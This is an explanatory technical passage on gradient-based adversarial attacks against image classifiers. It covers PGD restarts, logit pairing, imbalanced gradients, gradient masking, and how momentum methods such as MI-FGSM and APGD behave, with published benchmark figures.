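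Gowal and colleagues measured how often this happens by drawing the weights of such classifiers at random a million times. With two starts, PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes had an adversarial example. Gradient masking cannot explain these failures, because the logits of a linear classifier have exact, constant gradients.

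On deep networks trained on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found that additional restarts soon stopped helping. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with the same number of gradient computations, lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 44.51% to 44.05% and that of a TRADES network from 53.70% to 53.07%. These differences are small, but switching attacks can change how models compare. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with denoising layers appeared more robust than a similar one without them, but under the targeted attack the two were about equally robust.

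### Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments

If a network's loss has many local optima, the result of an attack might depend heavily on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues tested this with ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first traced the loss during 20 PGD runs from random points around the same image. It rose in much the same way each time and soon levelled off.

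The experiment with 100,000 random starts per image used five images from each dataset, and each run continued until its loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered closely for each image and network, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The runs reached different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the budget would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The networks therefore had many separate peaks of similar height, so it seemed to matter little which one an attack climbed.

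They conjectured from this that no other gradient attack would do much better than PGD. They compared the clustered losses with the common belief that the many minima of a neural network's training loss have similar values. They also expected that a network trained to resist PGD would resist other gradient attacks.

However, some starts can succeed and others fail even when their final losses are similar, because those losses can lie on both sides of the value at which the label changes. On Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, using 20 starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. Gowal and colleagues later used 1,800 starts of 1,000 steps each on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had released for public testing, and measured a robust accuracy of 88.21%, below the published 89.62%. They found that this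 network's logits do not vary smoothly near the data, which makes restarts more important.

Restarts can matter on CIFAR-10 too. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered one network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, a drop small enough to suggest that the attack had converged. But with 1,000 random restarts, an outside evaluator measured 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

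### Logit pairing

A much clearer exception to Mądry and colleagues' findings came from a group of defences that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. One form of it minimises

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x + \delta^*)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the logits, $D$ measures their distance, and $\delta^*$ is the change found by the training attack. Two cheaper methods use no attack in training. Clean logit pairing (CLP) makes the logits of different unmodified images similar, and logit squeezing (LSQ) keeps logits small. Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

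In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model with the same budget of 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said their published figures came from unreleased models.

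Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that ALP sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image. Attacks needed more steps to climb this surface, but with enough of them they almost always succeeded. In this case, the original attack fell short mainly because it stopped too early.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied all three methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained their own CLP and LSQ networks because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. Their plots showed surfaces with many local maxima, so they searched for better step sizes and restarted the attack many times. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

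| Network | Data | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP | MNIST | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| LSQ | CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP | CIFAR-10 | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
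| ALP, fine-tuned | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels, and the stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 levels, with 10,000 restarts in the last column. On the other datasets, the default attack took 10 steps of 2 levels, and the stronger attack took 400 steps of 4 levels, with 100 restarts.

The budget allowed each pixel to move 76.5 levels in either direction, a range of 153 levels, but the default MNIST attack could move a pixel by at most 102. A pixel that started at one limit therefore could not reach the other. Better steps removed this problem, but restarts still lowered the LSQ network's accuracy by another 34 points. On CIFAR-10, better steps lowered LSQ's accuracy by 20 points and restarts by only 5 more. Local optima therefore hindered the attack more than an unfinished search did on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10.

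Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs around single MNIST images, much as Mądry and colleagues had done. On the CLP network, the losses were not always close together. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$, which guarantees an error with ten classes. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a new defence will produce the narrow band of losses that Mądry and colleagues saw on their networks.

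A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 44.8% for CLP and 54.1% for LSQ. It did better than default PGD but worse than PGD with larger steps. Since SPSA does not use the network's own gradient, its limited success suggests that the loss surface itself was rugged.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ALP kept some of its robustness under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP's small advantage over adversarial training was real or whether the attack still missed some adversarial examples because ALP had distorted the loss surface.

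### Imbalanced gradients

A loss surface without many small peaks can still mislead an attack if the gradients of two parts of the loss point in opposite directions. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of $\nabla_x z_{\max}$, which raises the largest wrong logit, and $\nabla_x(-z_y)$, which lowers the correct one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack can be misled when one of these terms dominates.

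In their one-dimensional example, the image is at 0, the attacker may move 2 units either way, and the adversarial example is at −2. If the first term has a slope of −1 and the second has a slope of +3, their sum has a slope of +2, so the attack moves right. It ends at position +2, where the classifier is still correct. The first term alone would have led it left to the adversarial example.

To measure this in an image, Ma and colleagues consider only the pixel values where the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the absolute gradient of the full margin over the values where the first term is larger, giving $r_1$, and over those where the second is larger, giving $r_2$. The gradient imbalance ratio is then

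$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

They tested 17 defences on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using Margin Decomposition (MD), an attack that raises only one term of the margin for 20 steps, then uses the full margin for 80. On six defences, MD beat the best of four other untargeted attacks by more than 2 points. The table shows the four defences with the most imbalanced gradients, including Feature Scattering, whose masked gradients Naseer and colleagues also studied. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum.

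| Defence | PGD | PGD, 100 restarts | MI-FGSM | MD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.48% | 70.70% | 73.25% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.64% | 64.10% | 70.79% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.86% | 56.00% | 62.41% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 60.95% | 64.08% | 51.52% | 39.39% | 36.61% |

Neither 100 restarts nor momentum came close to MD on any of the four. Ma and colleagues suggest that the imbalance extends over wide regions, so a random start rarely escapes it and momentum can carry the attack further in the wrong direction. They ran the restart and momentum attacks on only 1,000 images, so the small differences between these attacks and PGD are weak evidence that momentum weakens the attack, though on bilateral adversarial training it helped by about 9 points.

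The problem also affected only certain attacks. AutoAttack left all four defences with lower accuracy than MD did, and an ensemble that included MD improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points. Choosing a target class did not by itself solve the problem. PGD with a small fixed step still left the adversarial interpolation defence with 66.30% accuracy when it targeted every wrong class in turn.

Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing as one cause, because it makes the wrong classes' logits more uniform and weakens their gradients. They trained the same network with and without it. For an ordinarily trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but MD still reduced accuracy to 0%. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15% without making it more robust, since accuracy under MD fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

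A high imbalance ratio does not prove that an evaluation is wrong. The defence MART had a higher ratio than another defence, sensible adversarial training, but its robustness under MD was more than 11 points higher. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image, and an attack may leave the imbalanced region after a few steps.

### Entrapment and gradient masking

When an attack gets stuck, the evaluator needs to know whether the model or the attack is the cause. Pintor and colleagues distinguish failures caused by the model and the loss, which occur whatever the attack does, from failures in the search, such as too few steps or a poor step size. They place bad local optima in the second group but propose fixing them by changing the loss, so their classification does not fully separate the two kinds of failure.

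Changing the attack while keeping the model fixed is a practical way to tell whether the attack's settings, the network's surface or the loss is at fault. On the ALP model for ImageNet, more steps were enough, so the original attack was at fault. On the LSQ network for MNIST, accuracy was still 39% after 200 large steps and fell to 5% only after 10,000 restarts, which suggests that the network's surface was the problem. Gowal and colleagues' classifiers are linear, so the trap comes from the loss. Ma and colleagues' results support the same explanation for deep networks. Against adversarial interpolation, SPSA succeeded on 24.8% of images with its usual loss and on 40.3% with the losses from MD.

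The line between entrapment and gradient masking is blurred for a similar reason. Consider a loss that rises steadily but has small ripples:

$$L(\delta) = 0.1\,\delta + 0.05 \sin(20\,\delta), \qquad L'(\delta) = 0.1 + \cos(20\,\delta).$$

Between −8 and 8, the loss has about 50 local maxima. An attack with tiny steps stops at the nearest one, which is entrapment. For an attack with long steps, the slope points the right way at only 53% of points, hardly better than chance, which is gradient masking. Every gradient is exact in both cases. It describes the loss correctly over a distance of 0.01 but gives almost no information about the loss 2 units away.

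Logit pairing produced surfaces of this kind. Mosbach and colleagues call this a particular case of masked or obfuscated gradients, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also classes the bumpy surface of adversarial logit pairing (ALP), with its small gradients near the image, as masking. Very long steps can sometimes get past the bumps. Croce and Hein found that a fixed step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed perturbation box, worked best mainly on defences that mask gradients.

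Imbalanced gradients are harder to classify. Ma and colleagues call them a new type of gradient masking, but the four defences in their table showed none of the usual signs of obfuscated gradients. PGD succeeded more often than FGSM, attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget succeeded 100% of the time, and transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones. Sampling 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that had resisted PGD also found no adversarial examples.

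## What momentum changes in an attack

An I-FGSM or PGD attack stops on a low peak of the loss because each step depends only on the gradient at the current point. Momentum adds a share of earlier gradients or earlier moves to each step, so the attack tends to keep moving in the same direction for a while after the gradient reverses. This can carry the attack across a small dip in the loss, but also away from a good point. Momentum adds no information that the gradients lack.

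### MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and APGD

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced MI-FGSM. The attacker chooses a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$. The attack then

1. sets the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ and starts from the unmodified image $x_0 = x$ with $g_0 = 0$;
2. computes the gradient of the loss at the current image;
3. divides it by the sum of its absolute entries and adds the result to $\mu$ times the previous total,
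$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1};$$
4. moves every pixel by one step in the direction of the total, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken $T$ steps, and returns the last image.

The total $g_t$ is often called the velocity. With $\mu = 0$, the method is I-FGSM. The division in step 3 scales every gradient to the same overall size. Dong and colleagues added it because gradients varied greatly in size from step to step, and one steep gradient could otherwise outweigh all the others. The step size $\epsilon/T$ keeps the image within the budget without clipping, but a pixel can reach its limit only by changing in the same direction at every step.

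Dong and colleagues claimed that momentum steadies the attack's direction and helps it escape poor local maxima. They borrowed the idea from neural network training, where momentum helps the search pass through narrow valleys and over small humps. They mainly wanted to improve transfer attacks. They argued that I-FGSM easily settles on a poor local maximum specific to the attacked network, so its adversarial examples fail on other networks.

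NI-FGSM uses a form of momentum due to Nesterov. It computes the gradient at the point towards which the velocity is already carrying the image:

$$x_t^{\text{ahead}} = x_t + \alpha \mu\, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t^{\text{ahead}}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t^{\text{ahead}}, y)\|_1}.$$

The sign step is the same as before. If the loss falls just ahead, the attack can detect this one step earlier.

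The distance to NI-FGSM's look-ahead point depends on how the gradients are normalised. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each gradient is scaled so that its absolute entries add up to 1, a typical entry of $g_t$ after five steps is at most about 0.00003, and the look-ahead point is almost identical to the current image. The library torchattacks divides by the mean absolute entry instead, which makes every entry 150,528 times larger. This doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the total. In NI-FGSM, with the library's default decay of 1 and step size of 2/255, five identical gradients put the look-ahead point an average of 10/255 from the current image, more than the default budget of 8/255. Two implementations of NI-FGSM may therefore behave quite differently.

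APGD, the attack at the core of AutoAttack, adds a share of the previous move rather than of previous gradients. With step size $\eta$, the max-norm version is

$$z = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big), \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

Each APGD move is three-quarters of an ordinary PGD step plus a quarter of the previous move. Croce and Hein included the previous move because APGD's early steps are very large, and they wanted earlier steps to influence the current one.

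The two kinds of momentum also differ when a pixel reaches its perturbation limit. A pixel held at its limit has not moved, so APGD has no movement to carry into the next step. MI-FGSM with larger steps and clipping keeps adding to that pixel's velocity. If the gradient later points inwards, the pixel stays at its limit until the velocity changes sign.

### Crossing a peak in one dimension

If the attacker can change only one pixel, dividing the gradient by its absolute value leaves +1 or −1. While the loss rises to the right, MI-FGSM's velocity with a decay of 0.75 grows from 1 to 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and so on towards $1/(1 - 0.75) = 4$. Suppose that it is close to 4 when a step takes the pixel past a peak. The gradient is now −1, and the velocity becomes

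$$0.75 \times 4 - 1 = 2, \qquad 0.75 \times 2 - 1 = 0.5, \qquad 0.75 \times 0.5 - 1 = -0.625 .$$

The attack takes two more steps to the right before it turns back. I-FGSM would have turned back immediately.

With a decay of 1, the velocity is the number of upward gradients minus the number of downward ones. An attack that climbs for four steps to a peak has a velocity of 4, which then falls to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The attack therefore goes about as far past the peak as it climbed to reach it. The table gives the same calculation for other decay factors. Its last column shows $(1+\mu)/(1-\mu)$, the number of equally weighted gradients that would reduce independent noise as much as the velocity does.

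| Decay factor | Velocity after a long climb | Further steps after passing a peak | Gradients effectively averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (I-FGSM) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 19 |
| 1 | Grows with every step | About as many as it climbed | All of them |

An attack can cross a dip in the loss if it reaches the far side before its velocity changes sign. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ with a decay of 0.75. The loss rises from the image to a peak at $0.55\epsilon$, falls until $0.75\epsilon$ and then rises again. MI-FGSM takes six steps along the gradient, then two against it with velocities of 1.47 and 0.10, and reaches $\epsilon$ on its last step. I-FGSM gets stuck alternating between $0.5\epsilon$ and $0.6\epsilon$. But if the peak and the dip are both $0.1\epsilon$ closer to the image, MI-FGSM has one fewer step to build up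 velocity, and it turns back at $0.6\epsilon$, just before the bottom of the dip at $0.65\epsilon$.

In this setting, a deep dip is as easy to cross as a shallow one of the same width, because normalisation removes the steepness of the slope. With ordinary momentum, a steeper slope slows the search more. An image lies between these two cases, because normalisation fixes the total size of the gradient over all pixels but a single pixel's share can still change. If that share is a fifth as large beyond the peak as before it, a velocity that had reached 4 times the earlier share takes six further steps to change sign instead of two.

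Each extra step that momentum takes in the old direction leaves one fewer for the new direction. Suppose a pixel's gradient points left for three steps and then right for the remaining seven. I-FGSM moves the pixel to $0.4\epsilon$ right of its original value. MI-FGSM moves it only $0.2\epsilon$ to the right with a decay of 0.75, and $0.1\epsilon$ to the left with a decay of 1. MI-FGSM also returns its last image, which need not be the one with the highest loss. If the loss has a single peak at $0.35\epsilon$, ten steps of MI-FGSM with a decay of 1 overshoot the peak and end at $0.5\epsilon$ on the way back, while I-FGSM ends at $0.4\epsilon$.

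Momentum also can't help an attack reach a better peak behind its starting point unless the attack swings back far enough. In the one-pixel example of the previous section, the loss peaks at 3 and the adversarial examples lie below about −4.5. Starting at 0 with a step of 2, I-FGSM ends up alternating between 2 and 4. MI-FGSM moves back and forth between 0 and 6 indefinitely, whether the decay is 0.75 or 1. Momentum widens the cycle, but the attack still never goes below its starting point.

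Momentum does not always widen the cycle around a peak. With a decay factor of 0.75, an attack that starts within one step of the peak has velocities of 1, −0.25, 0.81, −0.39 and so on, which settle at about ±0.57. The attack uses only the signs of these velocities, and the signs alternate, so it crosses the peak at every step, as I-FGSM would.

APGD's momentum term is too weak to carry the attack over a dip in this way. After many steps in the same direction, each move has length $\eta$. From the first point beyond a peak, the next move is $0.25\eta - 0.75\eta = -0.5\eta$, so the attack turns back at once. If it keeps alternating across the peak, its moves shrink to $0.6\eta$. In one dimension, the term mainly damps oscillation. If APGD gets past a low peak, its large early steps are a more likely reason than momentum.

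### Zero, noisy and wrong gradients

If an overconfident model's gradient is exactly zero at the original image, step 3 of MI-FGSM divides zero by zero. A program that treats the result as zero gets $g_1 = \mu \times 0 + 0 = 0$. The image doesn't move, so the next gradient is zero too, and the total remains zero for any decay factor. NI-FGSM and APGD also stay stuck, because NI-FGSM has no velocity to look ahead with and APGD has no previous move to continue. This agrees with the ballot experiments by Mahmood and colleagues, in which an attack with momentum did no better than PGD until they changed the loss.

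The outcome is different if the attack is already moving when it reaches a flat region. I-FGSM stops at the edge, but MI-FGSM continues across at its full step size because it uses only the sign of the velocity. At a decay of 0.75, ten zero gradients reduce a velocity of 4 to about 0.23, which is still positive. APGD moves by a quarter of its previous move, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of only a third of that move.

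This works only if the program handles a zero gradient properly. The NI-FGSM code in torchattacks divides the gradient by its mean absolute value without checking that the mean is above zero. When it is zero, the result is NaN ("not a number"). Every later velocity is then also NaN, so the attack cannot recover even if there are usable gradients beyond the plateau.

With noisy gradients, momentum can partly replace EOT, which averages several random draws at each step. In the earlier example, a pixel has a true gradient of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. If the true gradient stayed the same along the attack's path, momentum with a decay of 0.75 would raise this to about 60%, and a decay of 0.9 would raise it to about 67%. To reach the same accuracy, EOT needs about 7 and 19 gradient computations per step, respectively, while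 momentum needs one.

EOT estimates the slope at the current point, whereas momentum averages the slope over the attack's recent path. A higher decay factor reduces the noise but makes that average more out of date. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 gradients at each step against k-winners-take-all. To average that many, momentum would need a decay factor of about 0.9999 and thousands of steps, and by then the attack would have moved far from where it computed most of the gradients.

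*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) uses momentum to handle this trade-off in an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs. Momentum reduces the noise without the extra queries that a larger sample at each step would require. The decay factor is about 0.5 rather than the usual 0.9, because with sign steps the higher value kept the attack moving in the same direction. By the calculation above, a decay of 0.5 averages about three gradients, which reduces noise but does not carry a normalised attack past a local optimum.

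MI-FGSM's normalisation can also make averaging fail. In *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) give an example in which the true slope is +0.25, but each draw is +4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, so the sign of a single draw is wrong 75% of the time. Averaging 100 draws before taking the sign, as EOT does, gives the right sign about 85% of the time. In one dimension, MI-FGSM turns each draw into +1 or −1 before adding it to the total. These values average −0.5, so more momentum makes the attack more likely to move the wrong way. The same error could arise in an image if the rare draws that point the right way have much larger gradients than the rest.

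An attacker can use both methods together. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined them in an attack called MIME:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x_t), y)\big].$$

At each step, MIME averages gradients over the defence's random choices $r$ and adds the average to the velocity, without normalising the individual gradients. Rathbun and colleagues tested it on two randomised defences. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of image transformations. Trash is Treasure perturbs the input by attacking one network, then classifies the result with a second network. MIME was more effective than MI-FGSM and APGD on both defences, so averaging at each step was still useful in an attack with momentum.

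In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) also combined averaged gradients with momentum, keeping several velocities with different decay factors. They tuned a BaRT-type defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A standard EOT attack left it with 70.8% accuracy, AutoAttack with EOT left 85.5%, and their attack left 6.3%. AutoAttack includes APGD, which has a momentum term, so combining momentum with EOT was not enough in itself to break the defence. They attribute their attack's gain to lower variance in the gradients, but they changed the loss as well as the optimiser, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from momentum.

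Neither method corrects a gradient that is wrong on average. Momentum strengthens whatever the gradients have in common, including a shared error. If a pixel's gradient has the right sign 60% of the time, independently at each step, the majority of seven signs is right 71% of the time. But if each sign is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

Replacing parts of a defence with approximations can cause such errors. BaRT's designers evaluated it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that some of these networks imitated their transformations poorly. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further across a 224 by 224 image. The researchers built a version of BaRT with only differentiable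 transformations and attacked it with PGD and EOT, changing only the source of the gradient. Accuracy was 65.3% with gradients from the trained networks and 26.1% with exact gradients. Even computing gradients as if every transformation did nothing made the attack stronger than using the trained networks, reducing accuracy to 41.3%. EOT reduced the noise in all three attacks but could not remove the bias caused by the approximations, and there is no reason to expect that momentum would.

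### Sign steps and convergence

An attack converges if its loss approaches the highest value within the budget as the number of steps grows. Sign steps of a fixed size can cycle around a peak forever, and Karimireddy and colleagues showed that sign steps can fail even when the step size is free to change. They minimise the function

$$f(a, b) = c\,|a + b| + |a - b|, \qquad 0 < c < 1,$$

from the point $(1, 1)$. Turned upside down, this is a loss with a sharp ridge along $a = b$ that rises gently to a single peak at $(0, 0)$. The slope across the ridge is steeper than the slope along it, so the two entries of the gradient always have opposite signs. Each sign step therefore raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount. Their sum stays at 2, and the search never gets closer to the peak along the ridge, whatever its step sizes.

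Karimireddy and colleagues write that their counterexamples extend to sign steps with momentum. In this example, the outcome depends on $c$. If the search alternates from one side of the ridge to the other, the part of the gradient across the ridge changes sign every time and largely cancels, leaving a velocity of size $1/(1+\mu)$. The part along the ridge accumulates to $c/(1-\mu)$. Once the second is larger, both coordinates move towards the peak, which requires

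$$c > \frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu} .$$

For a decay of 0.75, $c$ must therefore exceed 1/7. At $c = 0.5$, the attack with momentum moves along the ridge from its second step, but at $c = 0.1$ it keeps alternating across the ridge and makes no progress. So Dong and colleagues' claim about steadier directions is right for some ridges, but for any fixed decay below 1, it fails if the slope along the ridge is gentle enough.

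*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* proposes a different way to scale the steps. Where a sign step divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value, AdaGrad, a standard method for training networks, divides it by the root mean square of that entry's past gradients, so a gradient that shrinks near a peak produces a shorter step. The paper applies the same idea to the velocity and calls the result AdaMI:

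$$v_{t+1} = \beta\, v_t + (1 - \beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\right),$$

where $g_{t+1}$ is the velocity from MI-FGSM, the operations apply to each pixel separately, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\beta = 0$ and $\delta$ negligible, the fraction is the sign of the velocity, and the method becomes MI-FGSM.

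In the one-pixel example with a decay of 0.75, suppose that $\beta = 0.9$ and the velocity has long been close to 4. After the peak, the velocities are 2 and 0.5 as before, but AdaMI's two extra moves are about $0.52\alpha$ and $0.14\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$ each, so it overshoots by about two-thirds of a step rather than two steps. It returns to the peak sooner, but it is less likely to cross a dip and reach a higher peak beyond.

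The paper proves that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave. After $T$ steps, the gap between the highest loss and the loss at the average of all the images visited is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof also assumes bounded gradients, step sizes that shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and a decay factor that shrinks to zero as $\mu\lambda^{t-1}$. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.999 and attacks take ten steps, so the decay factor falls by less than 1%. The attack also returns its last image rather than the average that the proof covers.

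Concavity is the most restrictive assumption. The paper justifies it by noting that a successful attack raises the loss and that the budget is small, but a loss can rise without being concave. If the loss were concave, its value at any point between two images would be at least as high as the lower of its values at those images. Mądry and colleagues found dips between the end points of their PGD runs, so the losses of their networks are not concave. A concave loss also has no poor local maxima, so the theorem cannot support the claim that momentum helps an attack escape them.

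An earlier momentum attack by some of the same researchers already had a convergence guarantee on convex problems similar to AdaMI's, although the AdaMI paper suggests that AdaMI may be the first with one. In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had analysed the convergence of MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM. The theory of ordinary momentum does not apply to these attacks because clipping, normalisation and the sign function interact. Much of that theory also requires the momentum parameter to fall steadily to 0 or rise steadily to 1, while attackers usually keep it constant. Their method, AdaMSI-FGM, adjusts the parameter according to the size of recent gradients and replaces the sign with an adaptive step. They proved that its average loss approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ on convex problems. This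 guarantee comes from how the method scales its steps, since, as they pointed out, removing the momentum leaves the rate unchanged in the worst case.

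## Tests of attacks with and without momentum

Momentum can help an attack by carrying it across a dip in the loss, or hurt it by carrying it past the best point. It takes experiments to find out which happens more often on real networks. Adding momentum changes the measured accuracy by less than one percentage point in most white-box tests on robust networks, but it often doubles the success rate of transfer attacks between ordinary networks.

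### The original ImageNet experiments

Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images that every network in the study classified correctly. Each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both took ten steps, and MI-FGSM used a decay factor of 1. The table gives success rates, averaged in the transfer columns over the three ordinary networks that the attack did not use.

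| Attacked network | I-FGSM, white-box | MI-FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transfer | I-FGSM, transfer | MI-FGSM, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 26.6% | 19.6% | 44.1% |
| Inception v4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 26.6% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 28.8% | 27.1% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 49.1% |

On the four networks, I-FGSM failed on 0, 1, 4 and 14 of the 1,000 images, and MI-FGSM failed on 0, 1, 5 and 15. A perfect attack would have beaten I-FGSM by only 1.4 percentage points on ResNet-152 and by less on the others. When a network is undefended, almost every image has an adversarial example close enough for both attacks to find, so these white-box results cannot show whether momentum improves the search.

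Transfer attacks left much more room for improvement. Momentum raised the share of images made on Inception v3 that fooled Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. It also helped against three networks with ensemble adversarial training, though most attacks on them still failed. I-FGSM succeeded on 4.1% to 9.3% of images and MI-FGSM on 7.8% to 26.1%, depending on the pair of networks.

Dong and colleagues got higher success rates by attacking several networks at once and averaging their logits. When they attacked six networks and tested the resulting images on a seventh, which had ensemble adversarial training, momentum raised the success rate from 18.7% to 40.3% in the best case.

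### What transfer shows about local optima

Dong and colleagues attribute the gain in transfer to momentum helping the attack escape poor local maxima, which they take to be small regions where the attacked network errs but similar networks do not. Two of their measurements fit this explanation. As the number of steps grew from one to ten, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

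However, these maxima are poor only for transfer, since I-FGSM had already fooled the attacked network on nearly every image. In a robustness evaluation, escaping a local optimum means finding a higher loss or more errors on the attacked network, and a transfer rate measures neither.

Dong and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that momentum makes the perturbation larger in the $\ell_2$ norm. A pixel that takes seven steps of $\epsilon/10$ up and three down ends at $0.4\epsilon$, and one that takes nine up and one down ends at $0.8\epsilon$. If momentum raised every pixel's change from $0.4\epsilon$ to $0.8\epsilon$, it would double the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm without exceeding the max-norm budget.

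This difference remains in their experiments with an $\ell_2$ budget. The attacks take ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed length, so they use the full budget only if every step points the same way. An attack with steadier directions therefore again makes a larger change. In one of these tests, momentum raised the rate of transfer to Inception v3 from 65.3% to 89.7%.

Transfer must depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. FGSM moves almost every pixel to its limit in one step, which gives nearly the largest $\ell_2$ change that the max-norm budget allows. Yet its images transferred far less often than MI-FGSM's, though better on average than I-FGSM's.

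*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* gives newer figures for a 34-layer ResNet at half the budget, 8/255. Momentum raised white-box success from 99.6% to 100.0%, and transfer to Inception v3 from 20.6% to 36.8%. The images also became less like the originals. The Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ, rose from 11.7 to 30.3.

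In the same test, APGD's images fooled Inception v3 in 20.8% of cases and AutoAttack's in 20.7%, about the same rate as I-FGSM's. APGD's momentum term is much weaker than MI-FGSM's. AutoAttack is usually a far stricter white-box test than I-FGSM, so a better search on the attacked network does not necessarily produce images that transfer.

The benefit of momentum also depends on the defence. With images made on the ResNet, momentum nearly doubled the success rate against a defence that compresses images as JPEG files, from 30.9% to 61.5%. Against an adversarially trained network, it raised the rate only from 32.1% to 32.9%. Against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the rate rose from 19.4% to 20.3%.

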